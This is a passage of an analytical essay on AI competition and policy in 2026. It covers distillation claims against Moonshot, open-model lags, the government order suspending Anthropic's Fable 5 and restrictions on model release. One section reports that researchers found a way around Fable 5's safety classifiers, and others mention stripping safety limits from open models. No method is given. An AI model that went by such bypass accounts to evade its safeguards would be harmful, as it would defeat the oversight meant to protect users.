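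The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's count of days, Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. K3 followed in July, so the data could have been used only in the last stages of training. K3 was 95 days behind closed models when it came out, so it matched one released before Fable 5. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used distillation from Fable 5 to train K3, but K3 still did not match Fable 5.

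### China's defence, and how much distillation explains

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which developers apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute is over where ordinary industry practice ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, so using them this way can breach a contract without being illegal.

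When they met American officials in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the affair as extending older American complaints about stolen technology, and expected it to lead to controls on models and algorithms.

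The Chinese government encourages distillation. According to the Reuters review in AsiaOne, it wants smaller, cheaper models for its factories, but its documents contain no instruction for companies to distill American models.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three sources was neutral or offered a measurement.

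The lags give the two insiders some support. Meta was only 71 days behind with Llama 3.1 in 2024, and nobody has accused it of distilling its rivals' models on this scale, so distillation was not necessary for a lag of two or three months, at least then. But Amazon's Ergo is about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company risks more by breaking another American company's terms, so distillation could account for part of Moonshot's three-month lead over Amazon. Moonshot may also have better engineers for this kind of work, and one pair of models is too little evidence to show which explanation is right.

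There is more agreement that distillation leaves developers dependent on the models they copy. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of such models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Soviet computer designers depended on IBM in the same way, though copying a machine took them seven years, compared with a few months for Chinese AI developers.

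### What rivals learn without buying anything

Chinese developers would have had many other sources of help even if no American company had sold a model. Nearly two-thirds of the new foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) released in 2023 were open source, according to Stanford figures that Abiri cites. DeepSeek and its competitors could read the papers, study the code and train on the same public internet.

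People also carry knowledge between companies. Abiri cites an estimate that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them work in the United States and may never leave, but no secrecy rule like the one covering F-22 engineers stops most of them from joining a Chinese company. Contracts forbid them to take documents, but researchers who move still remember which approaches failed.

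Some AI secrets spread through theft. Axios reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal systems and stole details of how it develops AI.

A follower also benefits from waiting. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a company that starts four months after the leader pays about a third less for the same result, without copying anything:

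1 − 0.3^(4/12) ≈ 0.33

This does not fully explain what the Chinese companies have done. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 148.2 and GPT-5, from the previous August, at 150.0. It estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI. Waiting just under six months would have cut the cost by less than half, even counting the falling price of chips. The rest could be due to distillation, better engineering, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argued after the accusations of February 2026 that China's efficiency had not come from engineering alone. That seems fair, though engineering could still account for most of it.

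Restricted access to chips works in the opposite direction. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. DeepSeek trained on a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Without the controls, Chinese developers might be less than three months behind, and without access to American models they might be further back. The measured lag combines all these influences, so we can't work out from it how much each contributes. The study of Bell's transistor patents could use a clear date on which access changed, but nobody has yet used such a date in the same way for AI.

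American and Chinese developers learn from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers now build products on Chinese open models. They have permission to do this because the Chinese companies have published the weights.

### Giving the weights away

Publishing a model's weights spreads the technology further than selling access to it. A company that downloads the model can run it on its own machines, train it further on private data and see the probability it assigns to every token, which makes it a better teacher for distillation than any API. The developer cannot raise the price, read the requests or switch the model off. A copied file also works exactly as well as the original, so the downloader does not face the difficulty that turbine blades presented.

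A firm that downloads a model still doesn't learn how to make the next one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. So a firm using Kimi doesn't depend on Moonshot for the current version, but it has to wait for Moonshot or another developer to provide a better one.

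Running the largest open models also takes far more memory than a home computer has. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone fill more than a terabyte. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Many American firms have adopted Chinese open models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on this. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, firms choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and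 to support American open models.

Their warning is about use, but the releases also affect imitation. Before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a country or company that wanted its own copy of such a model had to train one. Afterwards it needed only storage and chips. American developers' lead over everyone else is therefore at most as long as their lead over the best developer willing to publish its models, even if the others cannot train a frontier model themselves.

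A model several months behind can still do a lot. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Semafor points out that users can also strip the safety limits from an open model, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account.

### What the leaders earn from selling

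All this suggests that AI companies help imitators whenever they put a model on the market. Sales also bring in revenue that can pay for chips and researchers, though some of it must cover the chips and electricity used to answer customers. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, yet Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When chips are scarce, a developer that serves more customers may have fewer left for training. A secret programme would not have to divide its chips between customers and training, but it would need someone else to pay for all of them.

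Customers provide information as well as money. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. If thousands of programmers accept or reject a model's changes to their code every hour, its developer learns which changes were good. A company that publishes its model's weights sees little of this feedback, because the model mostly runs on other people's computers.

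Lambert thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. He expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive, automated work, where a cheap model is good enough, which would reduce the leaders' sales. Mozilla found in August 2026 that an open model two index points behind Fable 5 cost 30 percent as much to use. Imitators can therefore weaken a leader without catching up if customers decide they do not need the best model.

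So far the revenue has not visibly lengthened the lead. Open models were two to four months behind in 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them are about three months behind now. The revenue may only have offset the help that rivals get from sales, or it may be too early to tell. Much of the leaders' recent spending cannot yet have affected the models compared here, because data centres take a long time to plan and build.

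## Restrictions on the release of AI models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and the American government began to keep some frontier models off the open market, mainly because the models had become so good at hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws very quickly. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to use defensively.

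### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

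Three days later, at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June, government officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a national security concern they did not define, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens inside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could affect any business whose software automatically sends requests to such a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models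 for everyone.

The letter did not explain the concern, but the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards prevent the public from doing everything with it that vetted partners can. A serious breach would have given anyone with an account something close to Mythos 5, which is the best argument for acting quickly.

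Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the bypass narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, open to scrutiny and based on technical facts.

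Anthropic later tested less capable models on the problems in the Amazon report. Several found the same software flaws, and all the models tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, a model from China's Moonshot AI that no American order could have withdrawn. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the Commerce Department's earlier tests of Fable 5 had also raised no significant concerns. The results show only that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, and a future bypass might still do so.

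On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the shutdown seems to have improved safety only modestly. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its future models, and computing power for testing and research.

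### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

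The order also creates a voluntary review. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Because the partners get access only after this period, the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order says that nothing in the section creating the review authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

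Other parts of the order are meant to spread the use of AI. They direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part in the review, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for malicious actors. The review might therefore make it easier for a rival to steal a developer's secrets, unless the government guards them as well as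 the developer does.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases.

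OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and told the government which partners were taking part. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already made much the same argument. According to Axios' source, however, OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. The order against Fable 5 therefore did not start those talks, though it may have made refusing look riskier.

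Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which partners could use their most powerful models early, OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. In July the government also took over this decision, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House did not approve private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the companies' partner lists needed government approval, while the White House still described participation as voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a government can choose who gets a model first without formally approving its release.

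### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the rules for the voluntary review in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It went through them with technology company staff at the White House on 4 August but did not publish them, so outsiders know about them only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

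The framework leaves out open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, note that open models do not yet match the best American models. But they trail by only a few months, so one could soon reach the level at which a closed model needs review, and anyone could then download it. Including open models would have had little effect on Chinese developers, who were very unlikely to volunteer for an American review, but it could have covered American developers.

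A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured the big companies that had read the framework, since open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as among the most sought-after things in corporate America, though companies were confused about the list. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

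### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies have also restricted access without being ordered to. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public in November, it offered Mythos 5.2, again the same model with fewer safeguards, only to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that applied for it. Developers also use unreleased models internally. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by one such model.

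On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

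Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei sees this as a first step towards limiting how fast AI systems build their own successors. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

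In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of these measures using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research would continue. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet, and Lifland, who favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, calls the uncertainty high. But two weeks without the newest model would plausibly slow researchers more than a later start to one training run.

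### Delaying use and delaying imitation

A pause on general release stops customers from using a finished model, but the developer can still use it. A delay to pretraining makes the developer wait too, because the model does not exist yet.

Restricting use does little to slow a rival that is already close behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos only four weeks earlier, and the public could not use it. OpenAI must already have been building a similar model, much as the two superpowers ran parallel space programmes. The match may not have been complete, since the government treated the later GPT-5.6 as the "Mythos-like" model.

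Restrictions could do more to slow rivals that rely on distillation, because these rivals need answers from the leader's models. American security agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3. If so, it could have collected them only from 9 to 12 June or after 1 July. The shutdown therefore cut more than two weeks from a collection period of less than eight weeks. K3 still appeared in July, and it is unclear how much better it would have been without the shutdown.

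The complete shutdown, rather than the ban on foreigners, interrupted access. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation had already got around its refusal to sell in China. A nationality rule would have stopped honest foreign customers but left distillers facing much the same obstacle as before. Limiting a model to a short list of known organisations should work better, although an imitator could still gain access through a single careless one.

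Delaying pretraining can shorten the leader's advantage, because rivals keep working. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the finished model also arrived six weeks later, a three-month lead would shrink by nearly half. The lead over a rival that depends on distilling Anthropic's next model would shrink less, because that rival would have to wait too.

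Researchers usually measure how far open models lag by comparing public release dates, so a long pause in releases would also make open models appear to catch up, even if Anthropic's real lead stayed the same.

### A model of whom withholding delays

Restrictions delay some people more than others, depending on what else they can use. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) built this idea into a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often have none of these options. The mathematical model also includes opportunists, who attack only when attacking is easy.

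Commey assumes that, under restriction, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the basic example, the illustrative values of λ are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, that the two groups' waits are independent, and that the developer keeps to its announced plan.

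The first proposition concerns how long each group has the capability. If later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, the expected total is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With ρ at 0.35, this gives 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

A second proposition gives the capability that immediate release would add for each group by a chosen date, t years away:

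ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the other factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. If q = 1 for both adversaries and defenders, release adds 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. Adversaries gain less because more of them would have had a substitute anyway. But if the model is much more useful to adversaries than to defenders, adversaries can gain more from release even though they find substitutes faster. Opportunists gain almost the full value of q because they have hardly any substitutes.

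The next two propositions use a simplified measure of harm to compare permanent control with open release. The case for release gets stronger the faster adversaries find substitutes, and there may be a rate above which release is better. This threshold is lower if many independent defenders add to one another's protection, as long as release reaches enough of them. But if opportunists would do enough damage, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

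The fifth proposition is about giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. If selected partners put their protection in place at a rate of μ a year, and public release follows after τ years, the chance that they finish before both the release and the adversaries is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. Commey's example uses μ = 2.5, so partners need about five months on average. The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would then give them roughly a one in three chance, and the 12 days of the GPT-5.6 preview about 8 percent. This is probably too pessimistic for both cases, because neither window ended with the publication of weights, and the public version of Fable 5 had safeguards. A longer window does not always help either. If adversaries need three months on average and partners need two years, even an endless window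 gives the partners only a one in nine chance.

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and counted how often each policy came out best:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Permanent controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

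These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3 percent of combinations, and with narrower ones, in 7.7 percent. How the share varied with each assumption is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations where opportunists did the least damage and in 38.2 percent where they did the most. The difference between the slowest adversaries and the fastest was smaller, at 25.3 and 12.9 percent. Whether to restrict a model may therefore depend more on how many unskilled attackers it would enable than on how quickly a foreign intelligence service could find a substitute.

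The assumption that waits are independent fits AI poorly. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, adversaries and defenders can both download them on the same day, so their waits may differ less than in Commey's example. Commey's model also counts sale through an API as controlled access, so the table can't show whether Fable 5 should have been on sale. The first and fifth propositions are more relevant to that decision, because they also apply when the restricted product is a hosted model.

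### The case for restriction and the case against it

The best case for restriction is that it gives defenders time and keeps powerful tools from people who could not get them otherwise. A restriction is also easier to undo than a release of weights. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. If officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, a short delay to find out may be reasonable.

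That argument is weaker for a model sold through an API, since its developer can still withdraw it. A delay also has a downside for defenders, because a hospital outside the partner programme has to wait while a well-funded attacker may already have another model. Foreign defenders may wait longest. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared benchmarks and a proper debate about who gets access, how and when.

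Critics also fear that restrictions will help China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the limits threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. OpenAI probably lost few customers over twelve days. The order against Fable 5 may do more lasting damage because it showed foreign buyers that they could lose an American model within an afternoon, giving them a reason to keep an alternative ready.

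The secrecy of the rules is a separate problem. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give early access to one political party and not the other, or hold back one company's model while releasing a competitor's. It still wants Congress to consider giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, and even training, under a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements yet, because the science of assessing AI risks is not good enough.

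## Proposals for a secret national AI project

The restrictions of 2026 delayed the sale of a few models, but private companies still built them and expected to sell them eventually. Some writers want, or expect, the US government to go much further and take charge of the most advanced work, as it did with the atomic bomb. If that work became classified, researchers would need security clearances and could go to prison for describing their methods. Only approved agencies would use the newest models, and the developers could not sell or publish them.

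A national project need not be secret. A government could pay for one and sell the results. It could also keep AI research secret without a national project, by leaving several companies to compete and classifying what they learn.

### The calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts at almost any mental task, could plausibly arrive by 2027. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. He suggested that AI companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

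Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of research ideas as well as model weights. He thought the companies guarded their work so poorly that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and that only a government could protect that work from a determined foreign intelligence service. He argued that a lead of a year or two, instead of a few months, would let the United States slow down for safety when it mattered most.

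In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. The commission did not mention classification in the recommendation, and seems to have had the Manhattan Project's budget and urgency in mind more than its secrecy.

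The commission has since given more prominence to other ideas. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) opened its coverage of the next annual report with quantum technology. In August 2026 the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The commission had just warned that China was collecting factory and business data that nobody can gather from the open internet. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on Chinese data and another on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to model weights.

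### Objections to a single project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argued against an AI Manhattan Project. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected China to try to stop the United States from building something that could dominate it permanently. China would probably notice such a large project, and could then spy on it, sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to guard its model weights and track its chips.

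The original Manhattan Project only partly supports this argument. The Soviet Union knew about it and responded with espionage and its own bomb project, not with sabotage. But the two countries were wartime allies, and Soviet leaders did not expect the bomb to give the United States permanent control over them.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examines whether Western developers should merge. Combining their chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow it down. China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A larger lead should make it easier to pause for safety, but pausing might be politically harder for a project that Congress had funded to beat China.

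The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought saw no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies. It tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation close to the government. It suggested that any central project could be limited to basic training and safety testing, with private companies adapting the models and selling access to them, in which case the national project would not be secret.

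Forethought has since looked more favourably on projects shared by several governments. In January 2026, its *AGI and World Government* argued that if AGI could lead to a world government, a coalition of democracies would be a better first developer than a private company or a single state. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a project in more detail. Sharing control among several countries is meant to prevent the concentration of power that Forethought feared in its earlier analysis, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Forethought has also proposed that international projects restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research itself, and leave useful ones such as forecasting unrestricted.

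### How the government obtains AI now

The American government currently buys most of its advanced AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. These networks are separate from the public internet, so the models must run on machines inside them. The questions and answers are secret, even though commercial developers supply the models.

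On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allowed them to develop their own where commercial products would not meet their security needs or suit the mission. They had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. One stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. Because of this gap, an intelligence officer in 2026 might have a worse model at work than at home, unlike in the 1940s, when nobody outside the government had an atomic bomb.

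The memorandum also limits suppliers' power over the government. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a model the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers for up to a year.

These rules followed a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. During it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic. But the NSA was already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the waivers allowed it to continue.

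That exception shows how dependent the government had become. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the biggest customers for a technology it "cannot replicate".

### Whether commercial and military AI are separating

Grogan (2026) claims in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that commercial AI and a classified national security version are separating permanently. The classified version would use different data, follow different rules and develop abilities that the public could not see or measure. Grogan finished the paper in March 2026, soon after the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from contracts, so a split looked more likely then than it did by the summer.

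For the underlying models, the evidence since then points the other way. The June memorandum makes commercial models the normal starting point, and even the restricted Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as the public Fable 5. A separate military technology would need its own training runs, and the government has shown little sign of paying for those on the companies' scale. It could be doing so in secret, but then it would have less reason to keep a waiver for a supplier it had tried to exclude.

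Grogan's claim is more convincing about data and rules. The memorandum orders agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models for secret work, and to plan high-security computing centres. If an agency trains a commercial model further on intelligence reports, outsiders cannot examine the result. Similarly, the encrypted GPS signal was a military version of a service that civilians used, and the same satellites broadcast both.

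Grogan also argues that governments should prefer open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw them. If governments did, their secret systems would start from files that anyone can download, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent split between secret and public AI. A long halt to public releases could separate the two if agencies continued to receive new models.

### What classification could hide

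AI companies already try to hide the weights and methods of their best models, so classification would mainly strengthen existing secrecy. The weights are the most valuable target, and companies could guard them better. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November partly to do so.

Methods are harder to guard because researchers can carry them in their heads. Someone who tells a new employer how an AI company trains its models now risks a lawsuit, but would risk prison if the methods were classified, as an engineer would for giving away the design of the F-22. Classification might slow rivals considerably, because it helps to know which experiments failed, and rivals can seldom learn this from the finished product.

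Secrecy could also hide how good the newest model is. Companies publish test scores to attract customers, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by a model that nobody could buy. A rival learned from those papers what the model could do. A classified model's abilities might stay unknown until a government used them, for example in a cyberattack.

Much else is already public. Grogan points out that DeepSeek built its V3 model with techniques that any research team can read about. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it saves computing power by calculating with less precise numbers. Rivals also already know that large language models work, so they don't need the kind of proof that Hiroshima gave for the atomic bomb.

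The hardware would also be hard to conceal. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and satellites can photograph a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Export controls are meant to stop a rival from making or buying chips, which secrecy would not do.

Many people already know how to train a frontier model. A government could classify their future discoveries, but they would keep what they already know, though that knowledge will lose value as methods change. Many of them are foreigners, who normally can't get an American security clearance. If they lost their jobs, they might take their knowledge elsewhere. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

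### What the government would add, and what it would lose

The government can do much to improve the companies' security without classifying their work. The June memorandum directs agencies to offer willing companies intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better protection for data centres. It also mentions distillation. Classification would add compulsion through criminal penalties, a ban on uncleared staff, and the power to stop a company from publishing or selling.

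Losing sales would be expensive. Grogan cites Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast that a single training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, which would pay for three to six such runs. Congress could afford this, but it would have to keep paying every year. The project would also lose the feedback that companies get from millions of customers, unless it kept selling older models.

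Under a secret project, customers would still want AI, and Chinese developers could supply it. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models (2026) says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, which is an argument for keeping the best American models off the market. But the report's first group of recommendations calls for building an American alternative to China's cheap open models. The government could pursue both aims only by using different models for each.

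The largest loss from secrecy might be talent. Leonard Adleman refused NSA funding for cryptography because he feared that the agency would classify his results, and AI researchers today have far better-paid alternatives. A patriotic appeal might still attract some of them, as it attracted scientists in 1942, when the country was at war.

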